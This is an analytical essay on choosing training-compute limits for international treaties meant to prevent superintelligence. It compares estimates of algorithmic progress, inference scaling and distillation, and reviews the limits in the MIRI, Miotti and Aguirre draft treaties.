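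Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as a human brain performs by the age of 32, using Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, and Grok 4 is not superintelligent. So even several hundred lifetimes' worth of computation does not automatically produce superintelligence. A regulator who treated 10^26 operations as the point where superintelligence begins would wrongly classify the models that have already passed it as superintelligent.

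No training run up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP has produced superintelligence, but that doesn't show that 10^26 is a safe amount. Cotra and Davidson estimated how much compute would be enough if experts had two to five years to work out how best to use it. A single run only shows what one company managed with the methods and data it had at the time. A second company might get much more out of the same 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and so might xAI with another year of research. The runs so far also don't show that the danger lies far above today's models, because their results are compatible with a requirement of 10^27 FLOP as well as one of 10^38.

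These failures deserve more weight the longer developers have worked at a given scale. In 2020 Cotra ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the largest run of 2019, and gave the evidence less and less weight above that, down to none at 10^27. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor and very little from the higher ones. Epoch AI accounted for time directly, by entering eight years of runs around 10^17 FLOP, two years around 10^23 and one year around 10^25. By the same reasoning, less than two years of runs above 10^26 FLOP should count as some evidence, but much less than a decade of them would.

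### Choosing a limit when the requirement is unknown

Opponents could use this uncertainty to argue against any limit. Governments that forbid companies to do useful work should be able to justify where they draw the line. If the purpose is to prevent superintelligence, the justification must be that superintelligence becomes possible near that line. But nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and serious estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. Governments therefore can't justify choosing 10^26 over 10^30 or 10^35, so they should not set a limit.

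A compute limit can be justified without knowing exactly how much compute superintelligence would take. Engineers who build flood defences don't know how high the worst flood of the next century will be. They decide how small a chance of failure they can accept and build a wall high enough to achieve it. A compute limit can be set in the same way. Having no limit is also a choice, since it allows runs of any size, including one large enough to produce superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten calls the jump from "this forecast may be wrong" to "so there is nothing to worry about" the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", and the reasoning is just as weak when the forecast is about compute instead of dates.

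Cotra's probabilities can show what such a choice involves. Suppose, for simplicity, that the probability of each anchor is spread evenly over the three orders of magnitude on either side of its median. The lifetime anchor's 5% then covers the range from 10^25 to 10^31, and the short-horizon anchor's 20% covers 10^28 to 10^34. If governments set the limit at 10^29, four of the six orders of magnitude in the lifetime range lie below it, which contributes 3.3 percentage points, and one of the six in the short-horizon range contributes another 3.3. The chance that a legal run could produce transformative AI is therefore about 7%. The same sum for other limits gives these figures:

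| Limit (FLOP) | Chance that the requirement lies below the limit |
|---|---|
| 10^26 | about 1% |
| 10^27 | about 2% |
| 10^29 | about 7% |
| 10^30 | about 11% |
| 10^32 | about 23% |
| 10^34 | about 43% |

A government could choose a limit without knowing the true requirement. On these numbers, it would set the limit near 10^30 if it accepted a risk of one in ten, and at about 10^26 if it accepted only one in a hundred.

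The table assumes the methods of 2020, and better methods have since reduced the compute needed in every row. If they cut it threefold each year, as in Astral Codex Ten's figures, the reduction over six years is about 700-fold. A limit of 10^26 set today would then carry nearly the risk that the table gives for 10^29, minus the probability that the largest existing models have already ruled out by not being transformative. The table also covers transformative AI, not superintelligence. Superintelligence would presumably take more compute, which makes each limit somewhat safer than the table suggests, unless transformative models trained below the limit could do the remaining research themselves.

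Risk is only half of the choice, since a limit of 10^26 would have prevented Grok 4. In principle, governments would look for the limit with the lowest total of

chance of failure × harm from failure + value of the models forbidden.

People who fear extinction consider the harm so great that they will accept a very strict limit to reduce the chance of failure by one percentage point. People who think present methods are a dead end put that chance near zero and see only the limit's drawbacks. The two groups could agree on every estimate of the brain's computation and still want limits that differ by a factor of a million.

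A better objection to the reply is that the probabilities are themselves opinions. Cotra gave 10% to the possibility that the requirement exceeds even the evolution anchor, and said she could see someone defending 25%. The probabilities at the low end matter most for a strict limit, and they are especially sensitive to assumptions. The 1% in the first row comes entirely from the lifetime anchor, and it would double if Cotra's 5% for that anchor were doubled, or under a different assumption about how the probability spreads around the median. No government could honestly announce that its limit had a 1% chance of failing. But it could compare the results under several people's probabilities and choose a limit that keeps the risk tolerable under most of them. This would support only a much weaker claim, but it is enough to answer the criticism that every figure is arbitrary.

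Governments could also rely less on such estimates by setting the limit close to the training compute of models they have already seen. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues that performance on broad measures is fairly predictable over short periods, even though forecasts over decades are poor. To set a limit a few times above the largest well-tested model, governments would only need to forecast the next generation or two, whereas a limit of 10^32 would require forecasting across more than five orders of magnitude from Grok 4. However, with the largest runs growing fivefold a year, developers would reach a limit set at ten times the largest run in less than a year and a half.

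## Why does a fixed compute limit allow stronger AI every year?

A compute limit restricts the number of operations in a training run, but a company at the limit can still improve its models by learning to get more ability out of each operation and out of the finished model. A limit of 10^26 FLOP will therefore permit stronger AI next year than it does today, and any safety margin will shrink even if everyone obeys the limit.

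### Gains that a limit on training compute misses

Better algorithms and better data both let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. The largest known gain came when developers replaced LSTMs, neural networks that read text one token after another, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. Cleaner training text also helps, as Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Her examples include Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute, GPT-3 and the much newer gpt-oss-20b. The newer model does far better on a standard test of knowledge, even though an inspector would record the same training compute for both.

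Depending on its wording, a compute limit may or may not count reinforcement learning done after pre-training. A recital in the EU's AI Act counts the compute from every activity meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. But in *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training. They argued that scaling laws describe only pre-training, that companies adapting someone else's model would otherwise have to recalculate its compute each time, and that fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. That last reason was a good one in 2024, but developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

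OpenAI's GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, although the exact numbers are uncertain. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New techniques for teaching models to reason then improved post-training so much that developers could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of the new post-training let $20 million of pre-training match the performance that had taken $200 million. A limit set between the two models' training compute would have allowed GPT-5 while forbidding the weaker GPT-4.5.

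Epoch AI did not expect this to last. Developers were increasing post-training compute so fast that it would soon rival pre-training compute, and after that they could increase it only by enlarging the whole run. The comparison also covers only the final training runs. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it ran more experiments.

A limit on training compute doesn't cover longer reasoning at inference at all. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for what such reasoning is worth, counted in orders of magnitude:

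effective compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference compute on each problem, it performs about as well as a model trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, or nearly 10^27. This estimate counts each tenfold increase in inference compute as 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. The factor of 0.7 is rough. In the studies behind it, a tenfold increase in inference often helped as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

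Many methods of adding reasoning reach a plateau beyond which more doesn't help, and they help most with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Developers keep raising the plateau, though. OpenAI's o3 made good use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Extra reasoning also reduces the number of tasks a model can do. If each task takes a hundred times more inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many, so Ord expects the first human-level systems built this way to be expensive to run. A model allowed under the limit and given a lot of compute for reasoning might still do remarkable work on a few hard problems long before it could do so for millions of users.

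Scaffolding is ordinary software that a developer wraps around a model. It splits a job into steps, lets the model search the web or run code, and makes it try again after an error. None of this is training, so a limit on training compute doesn't cover it either. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that most single improvements made after pre-training, including some scaffolding, were equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute. A model can therefore become considerably more capable after inspectors have approved it. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators add a buffer of about a factor of ten for enhancements not yet invented.

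Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT for 3% of the training compute. When outsiders estimate a small model's training compute, they usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, and a carelessly written treaty would leave it out too. But Epoch AI notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to copy the best existing model without producing a better one. Under a worldwide limit, distillation would mostly spread existing abilities. The exception would be models trained before the limit took effect, which developers could still distill.

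Another exception is when the stronger teacher is the same model with more time to think. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played thousands of games against itself using a search that looked many moves ahead. DeepMind then trained it to predict the moves the search had favoured, so the next round of search began from a better player. Ord thinks a similar loop might produce explosive growth in the abilities of language models. Such a loop takes a lot of inference, which would count as part of training under a limit modelled on the EU recital but not under a limit on pre-training alone.

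### How quickly the requirement falls

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a given ability takes each year. The most quoted figure, a threefold fall, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses more than 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023, and estimates that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, or fell about 2.8-fold a year. Its range of 5 to 14 months per halving corresponds to a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. The data cover only pre-training and end before reasoning models appeared, so the threefold figure is best treated as an estimate of past progress.

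Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to include more of what models can do. They fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, to a single scale of ability, and then used this equation:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much ability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the researchers needed models that differed only in size, and they had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models. The average k across these families was 0.168. They used this value to calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

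The estimate of k is the weak point, and it rests on only twelve models. The compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year in one Llama family and twentyfold in another, and the full range of estimates for k runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The researchers' central estimate rose to nine when they looked at the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable models.

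According to the same equation, ability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute were held constant, compared with 0.55 units a year for the most capable models while compute was growing. A limit would therefore roughly halve the speed of progress. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so a company with a fixed amount of compute would make a gain of that size in about three and a half years. The estimate of 0.3 is uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, so the same gain could take anywhere from two to ten years.

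MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method on newer models. For each level of an index that averages ten tests, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. The weights are subjective, and the post's overall estimate is a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A comparison between two Chinese models gave a similar result. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year.

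In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the sixfold estimate, objected that a few wasteful models had inflated the result. MIRI's author recalculated without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 and got 16-fold and 44-fold a year, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests, but he agreed that threefold was too low. The two ended up with similar forecasts. MIRI's author expected the compute needed to match a certain DeepSeek model to fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and Shah expected it to fall about 13-fold.

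Epoch AI reviewed all of these estimates, and its best guess was that the compute requirement falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though it called the evidence "pretty shoddy". That seems about right, and a treaty negotiator only needs to know that the requirement probably falls several-fold a year.

Suppose that a developer first reaches some ability with 10^27 FLOP. The time until another developer can reach it with 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth as much, is

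years = 3 ÷ log10(yearly fall).

| Yearly fall | Where the figure comes from | Years from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024: text-prediction tests, 2012–2023 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025: many tests on one scale | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI: best guess from all the estimates | 3.0 |
| 16-fold | MIRI: median across ability levels | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI: weighted average | 1.7 |

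Under the assumptions used for the hypothetical training run in the first section, a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 320,000 H100 chips, and one of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320. Inspectors could hardly miss the larger installation, but the smaller one would fit in a modest server room. The last column of the table also shows how many years a safety margin would last if a government set its limit a thousand times below the dangerous amount of compute. Multiplying these rates by Ord's inference gains would count part of those gains twice, because MIRI scored each model at its highest reasoning setting.

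### Why followers move faster than pioneers

The example is about catching up, which is easier than being first. A follower knows that the goal is possible, often knows roughly how the pioneer reached it, and can train on the pioneer's outputs. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, abilities that appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available in less than a year.

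The first developers to reach a capability level also waste compute, which makes later algorithmic progress look larger than it is. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took perhaps a fifth of the compute. If the compute requirement kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. More plausibly, Grok 4 was an inefficient way to reach that level. MIRI's method starts each trend line at the first model to reach a given level, so this problem can affect its results, although the rerun suggests that the effect on the headline figures is modest.

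The frontier rate is harder to measure because it depends on how well last year's methods would have worked with this year's compute, and nobody has done that run. In 2025, Ho and colleagues tried to estimate this using model families, so their figure is the better guide to the frontier. For a ban on superintelligence, the frontier rate matters first, because nobody has built superintelligence and a developer working under the limit has no model to copy. If one company did build it, either before the limit took effect or in violation of it, the catch-up rate would then determine how soon others could do the same with a legal amount of compute.

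A compute limit might also slow algorithmic progress itself. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared old and new designs in small training runs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In one comparison, which Epoch AI reproduces, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. If this pattern holds, much of what looks like a steady flow of inventions came from using a couple of old ones on ever larger runs, and a fixed limit would stop those gains. But as Epoch AI says, extrapolating so far beyond the experiments is a leap.

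Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a group at the University of Chicago, found that the biggest past algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which also suggests that a limit would slow progress. However, models improved a good deal in 2025 without much growth in training compute, probably mainly because of better data, and a limit would not stop developers from improving their data. Progress under a limit seems likely to be slower than the table implies, but nobody has tested this.

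### Thresholds as a filter and thresholds as a ban

Hooker's essay concluded that the thresholds in use were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Some of her reasons follow from the mechanisms above. She also argued that neither the US nor the EU had explained why it chose its number, that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that the laws define FLOP so loosely that companies could easily exploit the gaps.

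Heim and Koessler accept most of this but think it overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which is to serve as a first filter. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk because it is only loosely linked to a model's prediction error, which is loosely linked to its abilities, which are loosely linked to the risk. But they consider it good enough for a first filter because, with the methods available at the time, a developer can't cut compute without getting a weaker model. The EU, for example, lets a developer above 10^25 FLOP avoid the extra duties by demonstrating that its model poses no systemic risk.

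This defence is persuasive, but it doesn't carry over to a ban, because Heim and Koessler say compute alone should generally not decide what a developer must do. They allow exceptions for thresholds so high that they affect only a few rich companies, and a limit well above today's largest runs might qualify at first. They were also too confident in thinking that post-training was unlikely to let a model overtake others with far more pre-training. GPT-5 probably did so a year later, at least by one order of magnitude.

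Even supporters of compute controls concede that these controls become less effective over time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues at length for governing AI through compute, predicts that progress in hardware and software will erode many of them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, the reuse of existing models and fine-tuning among the ways around them. The most recent review, *Beyond Training* (2026), describes an emerging agreement that thresholds are useful for initial screening but can't be the whole regime.

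*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. A regulator that has to examine them all will want to raise its threshold, while a government that wants to keep the permitted ability constant has to lower its limit. Hooker proposes a threshold set each year at a percentile of that year's models, combined with other measures of risk. That makes sense for choosing which models to examine, but as a prohibition it would outlaw the top few percent every year, however harmless they were.

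### Tightening the limit

The simplest repair is to count all post-training, as the EU recital does. That closes the gap left by counting pre-training alone, but it doesn't undo the gain in efficiency. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of post-training replaced $180 million of pre-training, so counting it would have added little to the total. Developers can also use a large model to write training text for a small one, and the drafters would have to decide whether the large model's training compute counts towards the small one's total. Counting it could make a tiny model illegal because of the model it learned from, while leaving it out would let developers keep using distillation to build stronger models within the limit.

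Limiting inference compute is harder than limiting training compute, because the limit has to cover how people use a model, and companies can spread inference over many data centres much more easily than training. Ord considers a two-part rule that would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, and also any model above 10^24 FLOP whose developer has trained it to benefit from long reasoning. He thinks this might keep the thresholds workable, but would make them more complex and less clear-cut. The rule would also cover much ordinary AI, since developers now routinely train models to reason. *Beyond Training* sorts the possible controls on inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and criticises engineers and policy writers for mostly working on them separately.

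Governments could instead lower the limit every year by the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. This covers every gain that lowers the compute requirement, whatever its cause. A limit of 10^26 FLOP that falls sixfold a year would be about 5 × 10^23 after three years. If the true rate were threefold, the limit would then be eight times stricter than necessary, and if it were 16-fold, the limit would be 19 times too loose. Officials could correct the schedule each year by checking how little compute the most efficient new models had needed, though each correction would reflect the previous year's progress.

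An automatic schedule written into the treaty would have the large advantage of tightening the limit even if the United States and China deadlocked. Under MIRI's draft, a deadlock between them normally freezes the limit, which lets permitted models grow stronger. But with a schedule, the limit would soon affect small developers. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP takes about 160 H100s for 90 days, which many universities and start-ups can afford, and inspectors would have to watch them all.

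## Why do plans to stop superintelligence cap training below today's largest models?

A limit that fell every year to offset better training methods would soon affect developers with only a few hundred chips. Most of the draft treaties against superintelligence start at about that level, immediately forbidding any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. They are meant to prevent only superintelligence, which Grok 4 is not, but they would make it illegal to train Grok 4 again, along with dozens of weaker models.

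### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025 regulates new training runs by how much compute they use. Anyone may train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first show officials its training code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list, and officials can request copies of the unfinished model and halt the run if its abilities worry them. The agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception.

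A stricter limit of 10^23 operations applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. "Training" covers any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer couldn't stop pre-training at the limit and then continue with one of those. AI chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the total depends on how inspectors count operations. To prevent developers from exploiting this, the draft requires inspectors to count either all the operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

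The chip rule supports these limits. Chips that are in one place, work together or share a fast network must be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor if their combined computing power or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Two standard servers of eight H100s each are exempt, but adding a third in the same building brings all three under the rule. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. Big data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters covered by the rule might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely.

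The chip rule is meant to make an illegal run impractically slow on hidden hardware. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so 16 of them working at half speed manage about 1.58 × 10^16. Reaching the point where monitoring begins would take

10^22 FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days,

and reaching 10^24 would take a hundred times longer, or two years. Scher and colleagues give the same two figures, and they are right. Their assumptions are generous to a cheat, which is sensible in a test of this kind. With the slower chips assumed in the first section (10^15 operations a second at 40% of rated speed), the two runs would take about 18 days and five years.

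By the same calculation, the limit on post-training existing models would be easier to break. A hidden cluster of 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, or about six months at the slower speed, so someone could download a strong open model and exceed the limit on hardware that inspectors don't monitor. The memory rule would make this harder for the very largest models, because a trillion parameters fill most of the permitted 1,280 gigabytes before training begins, but it would do little to prevent it for smaller models.

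### Models that people may use but not train again

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues describe such models as only slightly above their limit of 10^24 FLOP, though these two used about four and five times that amount. They count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Under their draft, all of these could stay in use, but nobody could train a new model at the same scale.

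The plans let existing models stay in use partly because developers have published the parameters of many of them, and no government can recall files that thousands of people have copied. This also gives governments a reason to sign. Member countries could keep buying AI chips and running existing services on them under supervision, but would refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement.

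Inspectors would therefore need to distinguish running a model from training one. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together have to exchange data much faster than chips that run one, so linking machines with slow cables would prevent a large training run but still allow a chatbot service. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of an operator's declared work to check the results. If they still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

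The 10^23 limit would leave companies little room to update their models. In 2024 fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, which for a model of Grok 4's size would be roughly 5 × 10^24, or fifty times the limit. A company could still correct small faults, write better instructions for the model or connect it to a search engine, because the draft's definition of training excludes anything that doesn't change the parameters. But the model's own knowledge would slowly go out of date.

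Established companies would also gain a probably unintended advantage. A company that trained a large model before the agreement could keep selling access to it, while a newcomer could not lawfully train a rival at the same scale. The newcomer would have to wait until better methods made the same ability achievable below 10^24, and the draft restricts the research that produces such methods.

Leaving old models in use is safe only if they are not dangerous. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They also warned that every further year of progress would make it harder, perhaps impossible, to check what people use models for. A government that signed the same text today would be accepting more capable models than the ones they assessed.

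### The reasons for a low limit

Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities than compute. They concede that nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and they call their numbers a best guess. They guess low partly because they think a limit set too high could do far more harm than one set too low.

They also expect methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so models trained with 10^24 FLOP would by then be stronger, "potentially much more" so, than models trained with the same compute in 2025. This has probably happened already. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 could have been trained within the limit about seven months after R1's release. Even at the older threefold estimate, it would have taken about 15 months, and 21 have passed. So the draft would probably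 allow someone to build R1's equal today, although it forbids a repeat of R1's own training run. At these rates, a model as good as Grok 4 could be trained within the limit between three and six years after Grok 4's release, unless the agreement's restrictions on research slowed the fall.

Scher and colleagues call it crucial that governments act before a dangerous model exists. If a model could do catastrophic harm when somebody ran it, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be far more intrusive. The same would apply to a model that could do much of the work of AI research. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before human-level AI that could automate that research, because such systems might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. Their limit is so low largely because it is meant to prevent these earlier systems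 too. Someone who feared only superintelligence itself could accept a higher limit, but would have to trust governments to control everything that human-level systems did in the meantime.

Waiting would also make enforcement harder, because more AI chips would be in circulation and governments might build secret data centres once they understood what was at stake.

Governments have agreed before to limits below what they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required Washington and Moscow to give up more than four thousand warheads each. Scher and colleagues say that such precedents show only that an arrangement is feasible. That caution is fair, since Japan abandoned the naval limits in 1936. Their proposal is less demanding than those treaties in one respect, because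 no company would have to scrap a model it already has.

### Other plans and their numbers

Before the MIRI draft, Miotti (2023) proposed the same 10^24 FLOP limit in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, with regulation starting at 10^21. He was then working at the AI company Conjecture. His treaty would forbid the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any system above the limit. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so using it would have been illegal. The treaty would also explicitly ban human-level AI, regardless of compute. This is hard to reconcile with Miotti's later argument that a prohibition on superintelligence can leave other AI development alone.

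His draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers do most of their training in shorter formats. A company could argue that its 16-bit operations count for half or not at all, and the draft has no rule that inspectors could use to settle the question.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI set out the institute's case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website has its own draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has the same three training limits and 16-chip rule as the MIRI draft. According to a footnote, 16 chips is twice the size that the book calls clearly safe. The two drafts differ mainly in who decides. In the book's version, a new agency has 30 days to object to a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the run is approved if the agency neither objects nor asks for more time. A council of 15 countries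 can change the limits by majority vote, so neither the United States nor China could block a change alone.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, proposes a limit a thousand times higher in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He suggests capping training at 10^27 FLOP, which he chose because it was more than any model had used at the time. He would also cap the speed of any single AI system at 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly equal to 100,000 H100s or, on Carlsmith's best guess, 100,000 human brains. A system running at that speed would perform 10^27 operations in about 116 days.

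Aguirre can accept such a high cap because he doesn't rely on it alone. He calls compute a "somewhat blunt tool" that is unlikely to stop dangerous human-level AI unless the limit is quite low, and would handle such systems through strict legal liability and licensing, whereas the MIRI draft uses the compute limit to stop them. Aguirre also counts more compute than the other drafts do, adding a larger model's training compute to the total of any smaller model trained on its outputs. This prevents developers from using distillation to get around the cap, but it makes some very small models illegal.

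Another plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti co-wrote, would go further. Aguirre describes it as channelling all frontier development through a single international body, with outright bans instead of rules that tighten gradually. He endorses it too, but thinks it would need even more political will than his own plan.

| Plan | Aim | Limit on training | Limit on running models | How the limit changes |
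|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Prevent human-level AI and superintelligence until developers can control them | 10^24 FLOP; regulation from 10^21 | No use of any model above the training limit | Yearly conference reviews it; a planned agency adjusts it, and may lift it on compelling evidence of safety |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Prevent superintelligence; deter human-level AI through liability and licensing | 10^27 FLOP; reporting from 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP per second for each system | International agency lowers it as methods improve, or raises it if that is safe |
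| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, 2025 | Prevent superintelligence | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for existing models; reporting from 10^22 | No fixed amount; inspectors check that chips do only permitted work | Agency head can change it for 30 days; a majority of 15 countries must then agree |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe to build | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for existing models; approval from 10^22 | No fixed amount; inspectors check that chips do only permitted work | Head of the technical body can change it for 30 days; the United States and China must then both agree |

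Aguirre's cap was well above the largest models when he published it in March 2025. Four months later, training Grok 4 had used about half the compute it allowed. The largest runs were growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate they would have passed the cap within another five months. Developers no longer disclose these figures, so nobody outside the companies knows whether a run has passed it. But the cap, which was chosen to affect no existing model, would probably forbid today's largest runs.

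All the plans allow the limit to be adjusted, mostly because their drafters expect to tighten it. Miotti writes into the treaty itself that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. Aguirre notes that if the compute needed fell 2.5-fold a year, as one study found for image recognition, a limit would not be useful for long. The MIRI draft has the most thorough way of tracking this change. It lets officials test models trained below the limit to see how capable a model can now be for a given amount of compute, and use the results to propose new limits.

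### A limit ten or a hundred times higher

The limits in these plans differ by a factor of a thousand, so what would governments gain and lose by raising the MIRI limit? Suppose, pessimistically, that a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the size of Grok 4's, would already be dangerous with today's methods. The last column of the table below gives the time until better methods let a developer get the same result from a legal run. The first figure assumes that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, and the second threefold.

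| Limit | Known models that developers could train again | H100s for a 90-day run at the limit | Years until a legal run becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | GPT-3 | 320 | 3.0 to 6.3 |
| 10^25 FLOP | also DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B | 3,200 | 2.0 to 4.2 |
| 10^26 FLOP | also GPT-4 | 32,000 | 1.0 to 2.1 |

Each tenfold increase in the limit shortens the safety margin by one to two years. If the dangerous amount is 10^30 FLOP, all three limits last at least three years longer, but each tenfold increase still shortens the margin by the same amount. This matters because the treaty's supporters want the time for research into controlling AI, and a limit of 10^26 FLOP could give them as little as one year.

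A limit of 10^25 FLOP would help less than it seems to, because the MIRI draft already lets people use existing models. A company could train something like DeepSeek-R1 from scratch, but customers who can already use stronger models would hardly benefit. The limit would help newcomers, countries without models of their own, and developers who need to replace outdated models. Most narrow scientific AI would gain nothing, because it uses far less compute than even the lowest limit allows. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. That is roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the level at which MIRI's inspectors would get involved.

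A higher limit benefits ordinary users mainly once it allows general models better than those already in use, but the limit is meant to prevent those better models. So the extra benefit and danger come largely from the same training runs.

A higher limit would, however, be much easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. Their rule requires finding clusters of 17. If the limit were 10^26, a hidden cluster would need 1,600 H100s to reach it in two years, so inspectors could ignore smaller clusters and have the same protection against an illegal run. A cluster of that size would cost about $50 million, more than any hobbyist and most universities could afford.

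This makes the case for choosing 10^24 over 10^25 look fairly weak. The lower limit adds a year or two of margin, but governments can count on that margin only if they can find clusters that the drafters expect to be hard to find. The case against 10^26 is stronger, because only about a year might separate the permitted runs from a dangerous one, and any delay in lowering the limit could use up that year. Much depends on whether the restrictions on research are effective. If they are, the margin lasts longer at every level and a higher limit is less risky.

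### Whether this is a general halt

Critics can reasonably object that such a plan is in effect a ban on AI progress. A ban on superintelligence alone is supposed to allow the larger model that a developer plans for next year, while a pause forbids it. The MIRI draft would forbid it too, so its immediate effect on companies would be that of a pause on frontier training with no end date.

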